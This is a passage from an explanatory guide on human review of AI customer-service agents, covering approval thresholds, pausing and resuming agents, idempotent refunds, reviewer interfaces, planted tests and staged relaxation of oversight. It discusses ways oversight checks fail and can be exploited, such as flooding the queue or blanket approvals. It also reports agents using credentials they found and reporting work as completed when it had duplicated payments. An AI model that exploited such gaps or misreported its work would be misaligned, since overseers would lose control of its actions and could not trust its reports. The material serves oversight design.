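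In one of the paper's simulations, making risky drafts more common raised the cutoff from 11% to 33%, because the extra checking congested the queue. The simulation models an ideal reviewer and doesn't measure real behaviour, but it suggests that carelessness is only part of the reason people approve faster under pressure. If the retailer sends its reviewers too many cases, they will probably decide for themselves which ones to skim, and the log will record those cases as reviewed.

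### A threshold that changes with the queue

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, propose that the software make this choice openly. A fixed threshold treats every review as equally costly, but a review that delays other customers costs more than one during a quiet spell. In their model, the system should escalate a case only if the expected loss from letting it through is at least the combined cost of the review and the extra delay.

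Suppose the retailer has ten cases waiting and 40 more arriving each hour. The reviewers are shrinking the queue by 20 cases an hour, so they will clear it in about 30 minutes. An extra case keeps the queue one case longer until then, which adds about 30 minutes to the customers' total waiting time. If each minute of waiting costs the retailer 10 cents, the extra case costs $3 in delay plus $2 for the review. If a mistake costs $100, the harness should escalate only cases with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, instead of 2%.

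Wang and Rachev's rule also responds to drift, a change that makes the AI less reliable than its risk scores indicate. For the retailer, this could be a new kind of fraud that its agents don't recognise. The harness should then escalate more cases at any given queue length. This holds only if the added risk outweighs the added congestion, because drift also fills the queue and makes each reviewer's time more valuable.

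They tested the rule in a simulation of content moderation with five reviewers:

| Threshold | Average cost | Severe errors | Average number of cases with reviewers or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 40.9% | 0.22 |
| Responds to the queue | 27.00 | 4.7% | 5.78 |
| Responds to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 2.5% | 6.14 |

Responding to the queue produced nearly all of the savings, and also responding to drift almost halved the severe errors. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The comparison with the fixed threshold looks unfair, because that threshold left five reviewers with almost nothing to do. Wang and Rachev also give the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers at 1.2 cases a minute can decide only 6.

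No threshold can help if more cases must go to a person than the reviewers can decide. Wang and Rachev calculate this limit from the long-run average, which can hide a dangerous period. Suppose the retailer must escalate 40 cases an hour normally and 90 during waves of fraud, which take up a fifth of the time. The average is 50, below the reviewers' capacity of 60. But during a three-hour wave, the queue grows by 30 cases an hour, and by the end a new case waits about an hour and a half. The parcel in an address-change case would leave long before a reviewer saw the request. The retailer therefore needs reviewers it can call in at short notice, or a lower limit on the agents' activity during a wave.

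Thieves can also exploit a threshold that lets more cases through without review when the retailer is busy. They can submit false claims during a rush, or open hundreds of chats to create one. Wang and Rachev's model doesn't cover this, because its cases arrive at the same rate whatever the policy. The retailer should vary the threshold only for cases that it escalates because of a risk score, and apply its fixed rules on large refunds, new cards and recently changed email addresses however long the queue gets.

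## Writing the request, pausing safely and handing over

Once a case is in the queue, the harness has to hold the action until a reviewer answers, which may take a minute or an hour. It then has to carry out exactly what the reviewer approved, and only once. Suppose a customer writes at 3 p.m. that a $450 espresso machine arrived broken and asks for a refund to a new card because the old one has expired.

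### The life of one approval

The retailer's rules hold this refund for a person. The harness then takes seven steps, and leaving out any of them causes a different failure:

1. Freeze the proposed action. The harness stores the order number, the amount and the card under a request number. If it stored only "refund approved", the agent could later send a call for $4,500 or name a different card, and the approval would cover it.
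2. Save the run's state in a database. If the state exists only in the computer's memory, a restart erases the request and the customer waits for an answer that never comes.
3. Notify a reviewer and set a deadline. A request that nobody notices has the same effect as a refusal, except that nobody tells the customer.
4. Record the decision, including who made it, when and why. Without a record, a crash could lose the answer, and nobody could later find out who released a refund to a thief.
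5. Check that the facts have not changed. By 3:40 p.m. the customer may have received the same refund through another chat, so an approval based on the 3 p.m. record would be stale.
6. Execute the action once. If the harness restarts after paying but before noting the payment, it may pay again.
7. Log the result with the payment company's confirmation number. Otherwise the retailer can't match payments to approvals.

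### Pausing in two agent frameworks

LangGraph, from the company LangChain, is a framework, meaning a library of ready-made code for building agents. A developer divides the agent's work into steps called nodes and can pause the agent inside any of them. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the software saves the state and waits indefinitely. When the answer arrives, it reruns the node from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it paused.

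Suppose the retailer's node gives the customer a $20 credit and then asks for approval of the $450 refund. When the reviewer answers, the node starts again and the customer gets another $20. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or making them idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "awaiting approval" is idempotent, unlike adding $20 to a balance.

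Some coding mistakes can disable the gate. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal programs normally use to report errors. If the surrounding code catches every exception, this one never reaches LangGraph, and the program may carry on without an answer. LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within the node. If a node contains a question about an address change followed by one about a refund, but skips the address question when it runs again, LangGraph treats the reviewer's "yes" to the address change as a "yes" to the refund.

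In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. When the model calls that tool, the run stops before the tool executes and returns a list of pending requests. The retailer's software approves or rejects each one and resumes the same run from the saved state. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python, each request includes the tool's name and arguments, and an ordinary approval applies only to that one call.

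An "always approve" option lets later calls to the same tool run without a reviewer's approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript adds that this choice still applies after the software saves a paused run and reloads it. Choosing it for the $450 refund could therefore let further refunds in the same run go through without review, so the retailer shouldn't give its reviewers this option.

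During a long pause, the retailer may change the agent's tools, so OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state. The matching code can then resume the run. The saved state can also contain passwords if a developer put them in the run's context. This is a risk because agents may use credentials they find, as happened at PocketOS.

A resumed agent still has the order record from 3 p.m., so the harness should reread the record and rerun the fixed rules just before paying. If the refund history, the card or the account's email address has changed, the approval should lapse and the case should go back to a reviewer. In an email example from LangChain, the reviewer can edit the message while approving it. If the retailer's reviewers can edit refunds the same way, the edited refund has to pass the rules too, as in Besanson's design.

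### Paying only once

A refund can go out twice even when the reviewer and the agent make no mistake. If the payment service doesn't reply, the harness can't determine whether the refund request was lost or only the confirmation.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services that failed in controlled ways. When a write had gone through but its confirmation was missing, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs. When the write was still on its way, the check found nothing, and 56% of runs produced a duplicate. When the network delivered a single request twice, 74% of runs did.

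Better models can't fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Li proves this by comparing a lost request with one that arrives late. Until the late one arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes a lost refund has to resend it, so it will also resend a refund that is merely slow, and the customer receives $900. Waiting longer than the maximum delay avoids this, but few services state a maximum. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before retrying still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

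The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code sent with the request. The payment service executes a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li let every write accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In that 4%, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found that a model was much less reliable with keys. They studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed partway, after some of its changes had taken effect. The agent's attempt to recover did lasting harm in an estimated 25% of cases (95% interval 16% to 34%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. In a pilot with 17 cases and one open-weight model, asking the model to give each operation a key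 made no measurable difference, because it gave repeated operations new keys. Li's agents may have done better because most used stronger models and only had to retry a call, while Trofimov and Novikov's agent rewrote whole blocks of code.

The harness should therefore create the key, but building it from the refund's details is risky. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that a key based on the content of each call would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. It would also have matched writes that the task required in 30 cases, 23 of them harmless. A customer with two broken $30 kettles, for example, should get two identical refunds. The request number from step 1 is a better key because the harness creates it once, before any payment. Two requests about the same espresso machine would still have different numbers, so the harness also checks the refund history.

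If the payment service doesn't accept keys, the harness should not retry automatically. In Li's tests, automatic retries cut the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. A refund with an unknown outcome should go to a person who can ask the payment company. When a service offered no way to look up past writes, the strongest models Li tested handed the problem to a person on their own in 87% of the relevant runs. They also duplicated fewer writes than when they could look them up (13% against about 30%). The retailer shouldn't rely on the agent to notice a duplicate, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

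### When nobody answers

The retailer has to decide in advance what happens when a deadline passes. Cloudflare offers approvals that can wait for months, but AWS lists approval workflows without a timeout as a common mistake and recommends passing the request to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises refusing the action if no one reviews it in time. An example agent from Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, also cancels the action if the review times out, and its timer survives a restart.

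For the retailer, the best default depends on the request:

| Request | If nobody answers in time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to a new card | Refuse, and let the customer ask again | An honest customer loses only time |
| Address change on an expensive order | Keep the parcel in the warehouse and alert another reviewer | Sending it to either address could be a mistake |
| Kettle recall | End the run and save the list | No customer is waiting in a chat |
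| Report of a hijacked account | Freeze the account | Staff can lift a freeze, but may not recover stolen money |

Approving on timeout would please customers, but any request that reviewers didn't reach in time would go through unread. With a ten-minute limit, reviewers would be too late for about 2% of requests at 40 cases an hour and 45% at 56. A thief could cause these timeouts by flooding the queue, and a reviewer who was unsure about a case could let it through by doing nothing.

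The deadline also has to close the request. If the harness refuses the refund at 3:30 and a reviewer clicks "approve" at 3:31, the click should have no effect. Otherwise a customer who had accepted a replacement machine in the meantime could also get the refund.

Stopping can be dangerous, as when some of Waymo's cars waited at intersections for answers during San Francisco's power cut. Pulling over is a better fallback because a parked car blocks less traffic.

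An agent can also do harm by stopping between two steps. Suppose a customer wants to swap an unshipped order for a different model, so the agent cancels the old order and then places a new one. If only the new order needs approval and nobody answers, the customer is left with no order. The agent should get approval for both steps before it cancels the old order.

### What the reviewer sees

A tool's name and arguments are exact but hard to read quickly. AWS recommends giving the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. The request for the espresso machine could look like this:

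| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund $450 to a card ending in 7731, which did not pay for this order |
| What it changes | The retailer pays out $450 and marks the order as refunded |
| Evidence from the retailer's records | Customer paid $450 with a card ending in 2208. Courier delivered the machine four days ago. No earlier refunds. Account's email address changed yesterday. |
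| What the customer says | The machine arrived broken and the old card has expired |
| How to undo it | Cancel before midnight. After that, only the recipient can return the money. |
| Alternatives | Send a replacement to the original address, give store credit after an identity check, or ask for a photo |
| Deadline | 3:30 p.m., then refuse |

The evidence comes directly from the retailer's systems rather than from the agent's summary. Here it includes a recent change of email address, a warning sign that the customer didn't mention.

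The agent's reasoning can help explain an unusual request, but the reviewer should see it last. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. They also cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

Listing alternatives in the request makes it easier for the reviewer to refuse, because they can still help an honest customer. In OpenAI's SDK, the reviewer can attach a message to a rejection, such as "offer a replacement", for the agent to act on.

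### Approving a plan or each action

Claude Code users seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests, but a good plan helps only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

The harness can enforce a plan that is specific enough. In the kettle recall, it can freeze the manager's list of 900 customers and amounts and block any refund that doesn't match it. A plan that says only "resolve the kettle complaints" gives the harness nothing to compare each refund with, so the refunds still need the usual checks.

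Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together. For refunds, the agent should prepare the batch without paying it. A reviewer who sees 40 prepared refunds together may notice that 12 are for orders sent to the same address, a pattern that would be hard to spot when reviewing one case at a time. OpenAI's SDK lets the reviewer approve some pending requests and leave others waiting, so one doubtful refund needn't delay the rest.

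### Keeping reviewers attentive

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to help reviewers think for themselves. They support these proposals with earlier research on automation and on people using AI advice. They ran no experiment themselves, and they don't report any test of the proposals on people approving agents' actions.

They call one group of remedies strategic friction. The reviewer might record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Either step makes more sense than just adding a delay, which didn't help people find rare targets in research that Becker and colleagues describe. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

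If a question added 20 seconds to every case, it would also raise the average wait at 50 cases an hour from 4.2 minutes to about 13. The retailer should probably reserve such questions for its largest refunds and for accounts that show signs of hijacking.

Another remedy is to help reviewers who join a conversation late catch up on its context. For the espresso machine refund, the screen could show a timeline of the order, the delivery, the email change and the refund request. The benefit of this for approving refunds is untested.

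Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. For rotation, they cite a 1996 study of how reallocating tasks affects people who monitor automated systems. Vigilance research also gives some support for breaks, but neither line of research shows how often the retailer's reviewers should rotate. The refunds that reviewers keep handling themselves would provide both rotation and practice, but handling them would require more staff.

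### Taking over from the agent

Sometimes an employee has to take over the whole conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this, run on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. From 15 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, and they handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. Standard problems made up about 6% of all chats.

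With the agent, chats about standard problems became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days didn't clearly change. Ratings for the chats that supervising workers handled themselves rose by 0.091 points, and the workers switched away from those chats less often.

A monitoring program told workers to take over when a problem exceeded the agent's abilities or a customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over on their own judgement. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish:

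| How the takeover began | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a technical limit | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 954 | +40.8% | +6 percentage points | −0.928 |
| Worker decided to step in | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

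The durations are approximations from a logarithmic model. The exact conversions are increases of 21%, 50% and 10%, and a decrease of 48%.

Workers could make up for the agent's technical limits by spending more time, but they did much worse when they took over after customers had become frustrated. The lower ratings don't necessarily mean workers handled those takeovers badly, because ratings fell almost as much when nobody took over. Many customers may have disliked talking to the agent. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that problems remained unsolved.

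Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to timing. The program usually detected frustration late in a chat, while the other takeovers came earlier. Workers also seemed to make less effort after late takeovers. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other two groups, and did less to seek information and offer solutions, though they showed similar empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought these chats could not be saved. Pay may have contributed, because Alibaba paid by volume for chats about standard problems, so workers earned nothing extra for spending longer on one.

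Random assignment supports the overall comparison between workers with and without the agent, but the comparisons between types of takeover rely on matching. Wang and colleagues paired each chat with a similar control-group chat, based on 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. Matching can't fully account for frustration that developed during the chat. The flagged customers may have had harder problems, or might have become just as angry if a person had handled the chat. Only 446 chats in the frustration comparison had ratings. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an earlier takeover would have helped these customers.

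Earlier takeover is still worth trying. The retailer could offer an employee after the agent has failed twice to solve a problem, without waiting for signs of anger. The employee should receive the conversation, the records and a list of completed actions, so the customer doesn't have to start again. If the employee later returns the conversation to the agent, the harness has to record everything the employee did. Otherwise the agent could refund an espresso machine that the employee had already refunded by hand.

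## Testing the oversight and deciding when to relax it

Even after building all of this, the retailer could discover during its first serious incident that a refused refund went out anyway or that nobody on the evening shift can log in to the stop switch. Staff can find many of these faults before launch by deliberately causing them, using test accounts and cards that the retailer owns. They should write down the pass condition for each test first, because a near miss is easy to explain away afterwards.

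### Tests before launch

| Test | What staff do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Score 1,100 labelled actions at several thresholds | The miss rate is below 30% even at the top of its 95% interval, with at most 50 cases an hour |
| Refusal | Refuse 300 test refunds | The payment company's records show none of them |
| Restart | Kill the harness at five points around a paused refund | The card receives each approved refund exactly once, and no request disappears |
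| No reviewers | Log every reviewer out for an hour | Every request ends in its written default, and late approvals have no effect |
| Busiest hour | Replay Monday evening's 80 cases to five reviewers, with the original timing | At least 95% of decisions arrive within the reversibility window |
| Surge | Add 100 refund requests within five minutes to an ordinary hour | The alarm sounds within five minutes, someone slows the agents, and no held action runs without approval |
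| Stop | Stop the agents from a phone while a script issues test refunds | The last refund comes within 60 seconds of the order and 15 minutes of the first bad refund |

The refusal test uses the payment company's records because the harness's log could be wrong. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an advisory review can record a refusal without blocking the action.

Jarmak also tests recovery by killing a system at five points in a task's life. For a paused refund, these could be:

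1. before the harness saves the request
2. while the reviewer is deciding
3. after the approval but before the payment request
4. after the payment request but before the harness records the confirmation
5. after the harness records the confirmation

The gap between payment and confirmation may last a fraction of a second. Random restarts will rarely hit it, so the tester has to make the program stop there. Sixty restarts at one point without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%. A computer can run 3,000 overnight, and if none fail, that upper limit drops to 0.1%.

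The busiest-hour test needs real reviewers because a script can't reproduce their fatigue. With five reviewers and 80 cases, the Erlang C formula predicts that one case in 20 will wait longer than about 7 minutes, and the replay tests that prediction. The surge should be larger than any the retailer has seen, since Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages before the San Francisco power cut.

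The stop test has two time limits because noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. An agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour can take 500 in 15 minutes.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

The labelled set needs a much larger share of dangerous actions than ordinary traffic contains. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items are defective, so an ordinary sample of 100 has two defects. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The alternative to ordinary sampling is to sample each kind of case separately and reweight the results to match real traffic.

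Suppose the retailer collects 100 dangerous actions, mostly from past fraud, and 1,000 harmless ones. The harness gives each a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those that reach the threshold. It also escalates every action that a fixed rule holds, whatever the score. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions escalated | Cases an hour in real traffic | Hourly cost |
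|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 of 100 | 120 of 1,000 | 257 | $594 |
| 40 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 117 | $434 |
| 60 | 20 of 100 | 16 of 1,000 | 48 | $495 |
| 80 | 45 of 100 | 13 of 1,000 | 37 | $973 |

The last two columns are calculated for a hypothetical set of 2,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. The cost is $2 for each review plus $100 for each missed dangerous action, assuming that reviewers catch every dangerous action they review.

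Plotting the misses against the false alarms gives a curve. Changing the threshold moves the retailer along the curve, while a better scoring model brings the whole curve closer to zero on both measures. A threshold of 40 would cost the retailer the least, but it would produce 117 cases an hour, enough to keep almost six reviewers busy. With three reviewers, only a threshold of 60 meets both conditions.

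Sometimes no threshold works well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* tested its 125 coding actions this way, with penalties of 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval and 1 for a false alarm. The guard avoided every miss only by escalating nearly all the safe actions too. The difficult cases and the 50-to-1 ratio both favoured escalation. If the retailer got a similar curve from its own cases, moving the threshold wouldn't help, and it would need to give the scoring model better information.

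### How much a small sample can prove

A 95% interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted tests, p is 0.8. The formula gives (0.864 ± 0.157)/1.128, or about 63% to 90%.

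When a sample contains no faults, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the fault rate. If the true fault rate is r, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for r gives a limit of roughly 3/n.

| Result | Observed rate | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode missed 9 of 52 overreaching actions | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Reviewers caught 24 of 30 planted tests | 80% | 63% to 90% |
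| Staff found no fault in 300 sampled actions | 0% | Up to about 1% |

If the retailer requires its reviewers to catch 75% of dangerous cases, catching 24 out of 30 in tests doesn't show that they meet that requirement. If they kept catching 80%, the retailer would need about 290 tests to bring the lower end of the interval up to 75%.

The 300 clean actions are even less reassuring. If the retailer sampled them from actions that ran without review, a fault rate of 1% among those actions would mean that about 19 of the 20 dangerous actions it faces each hour run unreviewed. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% would take 1,500 clean actions, and checking them at three minutes each would take 75 hours and cost $3,000.

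The intervals account only for random variation, not for gaps in the sample. For example, Anthropic's 52 actions omit overreach that nobody noticed. Repeating one kind of planted test 30 times also provides less information than using 30 different kinds, although the formula gives the same interval.

The load estimate has the same problem. The 16 false alarms in 1,000 are compatible with a rate between 1.0% and 2.6%, which would put the load between 36 and 67 cases an hour. The retailer can estimate the load more accurately by replaying a full day of past requests and counting the escalations, which needs no labels.

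### What to measure in service

The retailer should measure the time to a decision at the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of cases get an answer. At 50 cases an hour, one case in 20 waits more than 16 minutes, about four times the average. A three-minute review brings the total to 19 minutes, just under the 20 available in the earlier example of a late address change. The retailer should calculate this figure separately for each kind of action, because small refunds can wait until midnight, and including them would obscure how long late address changes wait.

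Decision times can also reveal approvals given without reading the whole conversation. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word conversation takes two minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in 15 seconds can't have read it all. Some quick decisions are sound, for instance when the order record settles the case. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a case open before clicking. Recording whether they opened the order makes a careful review harder to fake, but only planted tests measure whether they notice danger.

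The retailer should track those tests by hour of shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for aviation-security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection of planted images under high workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. To have an 80% chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 80% in the first hour to 60% in the last, the retailer would need about 80 tests in each of those hours.

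Planted tests cover only the cases that reach a reviewer. To find dangerous actions that ran without review, the retailer also has to track disputed refunds, complaints about missing parcels and reports of hijacked accounts, and check a random sample of the other actions. An account holder may take weeks to notice a theft, so recent weeks will look safer than they were. The retailer can avoid this by comparing each week's refunds at the same age, such as 60 days after payment.

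### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

An approval rate combines the quality of the agent's requests with the attention of the reviewer. If b is the share of dangerous requests, h the share of those the reviewer catches and f the share of harmless requests the reviewer refuses, the approval rate is

1 − bh − (1 − b)f

Three very different situations can produce an approval rate of 97%. For 1,000 requests:

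| | Dangerous requests | Dangerous refused | Harmless refused | Approval rate | Dangerous approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 170 |
| Poor agent, reviewer who refuses at random | 200 | 6 | 24 | 97% | 194 |

Planted tests can distinguish these reviewers. If the tests are as hard to spot as real dangers, the careful reviewer will catch all of them, the inattentive one 15% and the random one 3%.

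Adding a second reviewer and measuring how often the two agree doesn't solve the problem. In one of Jarmak's examples, two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is undefined because chance alone would also produce 100% agreement. In another example, two graders agree on 90% of items, but their kappa is only 0.44 because both pass most of them.

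### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted tests for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's new system for showing screeners images of guns and other threats during their shifts and recording their responses. The method, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image.

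The false images give screeners practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Airports also use them to score screeners. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), many airports, following EU rules, require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. It analysed 1,199,838 false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added an image to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew they were being monitored. The study compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

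Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing the covert tests. But screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real items, which they found 79% of the time. The retailer's planted-test score therefore probably overestimates how many real thefts its reviewers catch. The retailer can still use the score to compare reviewers or follow changes over time.

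Judging an individual screener takes many test images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean that the differences between scores reflected only real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person, which took an average of 214 images. The number of images needed rose over the four years as average scores approached 90%, because it is harder to tell who is better when nearly everyone does well. Scores may have risen because screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the images.

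Screeners can recognize some false images as fake. In the 2022 study of realism, 51 screeners rated 600 false images, and 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

### Planting tests in the refund queue

If the retailer plants tests at about the airport's rate of 3%, its 50 cases an hour would include one or two tests. Each of its three reviewers would see about four tests in an eight-hour shift, so each would need 25 shifts to see 100 tests and more than 50 shifts to see 214. The team's combined results would be useful much sooner, since 290 tests would take 24 days.

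The extra cases also lengthen the queue. At 50 cases an hour, a 3% increase in load raises the average wait from 4.2 to 5.3 minutes, so the retailer should pause the tests during a surge.

Staff can make the tests realistic by copying real frauds and changing the names, dates and amounts. Reviewers would soon notice if every planted case came from an account with no earlier orders. The retailer can check whether the tests are realistic by asking reviewers to pick out the planted cases from a mixed set. They should do no better than if they were guessing.

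A reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted test, so the retailer should also plant harmless requests that look suspicious, such as one from an honest customer with an expired card. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

Reviewers should know that the tests exist and what the retailer does with the results. Immediate feedback helps them learn from each decision, and the planted cases mean they see dangerous-looking requests more often. But reviewers may start to assume that any suspicious request is a test. Buser and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which screeners wrongly treat a bag as safe once the system tells them it shows no false image. They recommend frequent covert tests as well, because these make screeners expect real threats. At the retailer,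 an employee could pose as a thief in a chat and ask for a refund to a card the retailer owns. This would also test whether the automated reviewer and the fixed rules send the case to a person.

The retailer has to assume that reviewers will approve some planted requests, so approving one must do no harm, as in Anthropic's experiment. Four protections can ensure this:

- The review software creates the test without any real customer, order or card behind it.
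- An approval of a test produces no single-use payment approval, so the payment service has nothing to act on.
- The payment service separately rejects any request that carries a test number.
- An alarm sounds if a test number appears in the payment company's records.

Before giving reviewers the tests, staff should approve a few hundred themselves and confirm that no money moves. They should also exclude the tests from fraud statistics and from any data used to train the agent.

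### Utah's prescribing pilot

If the results stay good, the retailer will want to stop reviewing some actions. Utah is relaxing review in stages in a pilot that began in October 2026, which lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

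The stages are fixed in advance, and the company can't change them alone. Its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), sets a 12-month pilot and requires written approval from all parties for any change to the attached safety protocol.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, uses larger numbers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they are sent. Physicians then review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

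The table gives the chance that each group would contain at least one harmful prescription, assuming one prescription per patient:

| True rate of harmful prescriptions | Nolla, first 100 | Nolla, first 500 | Doctronic, first 250 | Doctronic, first 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 12% |

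If physicians found nothing wrong in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true rate of harmful prescriptions could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 clean cases, the upper limit would be 0.6%. These limits assume that the physicians recognise every harmful prescription. If they caught only half, the limits would double.

The first stage can therefore reveal a common fault but gives little information about rare ones. This may be enough for Nolla, whose AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Doctronic's list includes the blood thinner apixaban, where a mistake could do much more harm. Finding no errors in its first stage would still be consistent with an error rate of 1.2%. However, renewing a drug that a clinician has already chosen is an easier decision than starting one.

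The Doctronic agreement also lists benchmarks for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its review plan sets no required values for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) requires the company to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second stage. Without required values, the state and the company could disagree about whether the company has done so.

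About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the pilot was still in its first stage, with no serious safety incidents reported. Based on the company's analyses, the state rated the disagreements between the AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most, but it wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

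A weekly sample can also be slow to detect a change. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and a software update raised the fault rate to 2%, they would have a 33% chance of seeing a fault in any given week and would take three weeks, on average, to see the first one.

### Relaxing the retailer's review in stages

The retailer should relax oversight for one kind of action at a time. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority step by step within each class of action, without counting good results in one class as evidence for another. Some actions, such as refunds to a different card, should always need approval.

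Refunds of $200 to $300 to the original card are a sensible place to start relaxing approval. If a wrong refund costs $250 on average, a review costs $2, and reviewers catch 75% of mistakes, approval saves money only when more than about 1.1% of these refunds are wrong. The retailer can therefore require evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong before it drops the approval step.

If an agent issues 300 refunds without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. But a good agent could easily fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% would have only a 55% chance of passing. Allowing up to two errors in 630 refunds supports the same 1% limit and raises that chance to 87%.

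| Stage | Review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every refund waits for approval | At most 2 faults in 630 refunds, and reviewers catch at least 75% of planted tests at the lower end of the interval |
| 2 | Refunds run, and someone checks each one before midnight | At most 2 faults in the next 630 |
| 3 | Refunds run, and someone checks 200 random refunds a week | None |

A fault that the reviewer stops still counts against the agent, because nobody will stop it in the later stages. Inattentive reviewers would make a poor agent look ready, so an experienced employee should check the 630 refunds again without seeing the first decision. At 12 such refunds an hour, ten hours a day, collecting 630 takes less than a week. The retailer should then wait about 60 days for disputes before it counts the faults. In stage 2, customers no longer wait for a review, but reviewers save no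 time until stage 3.

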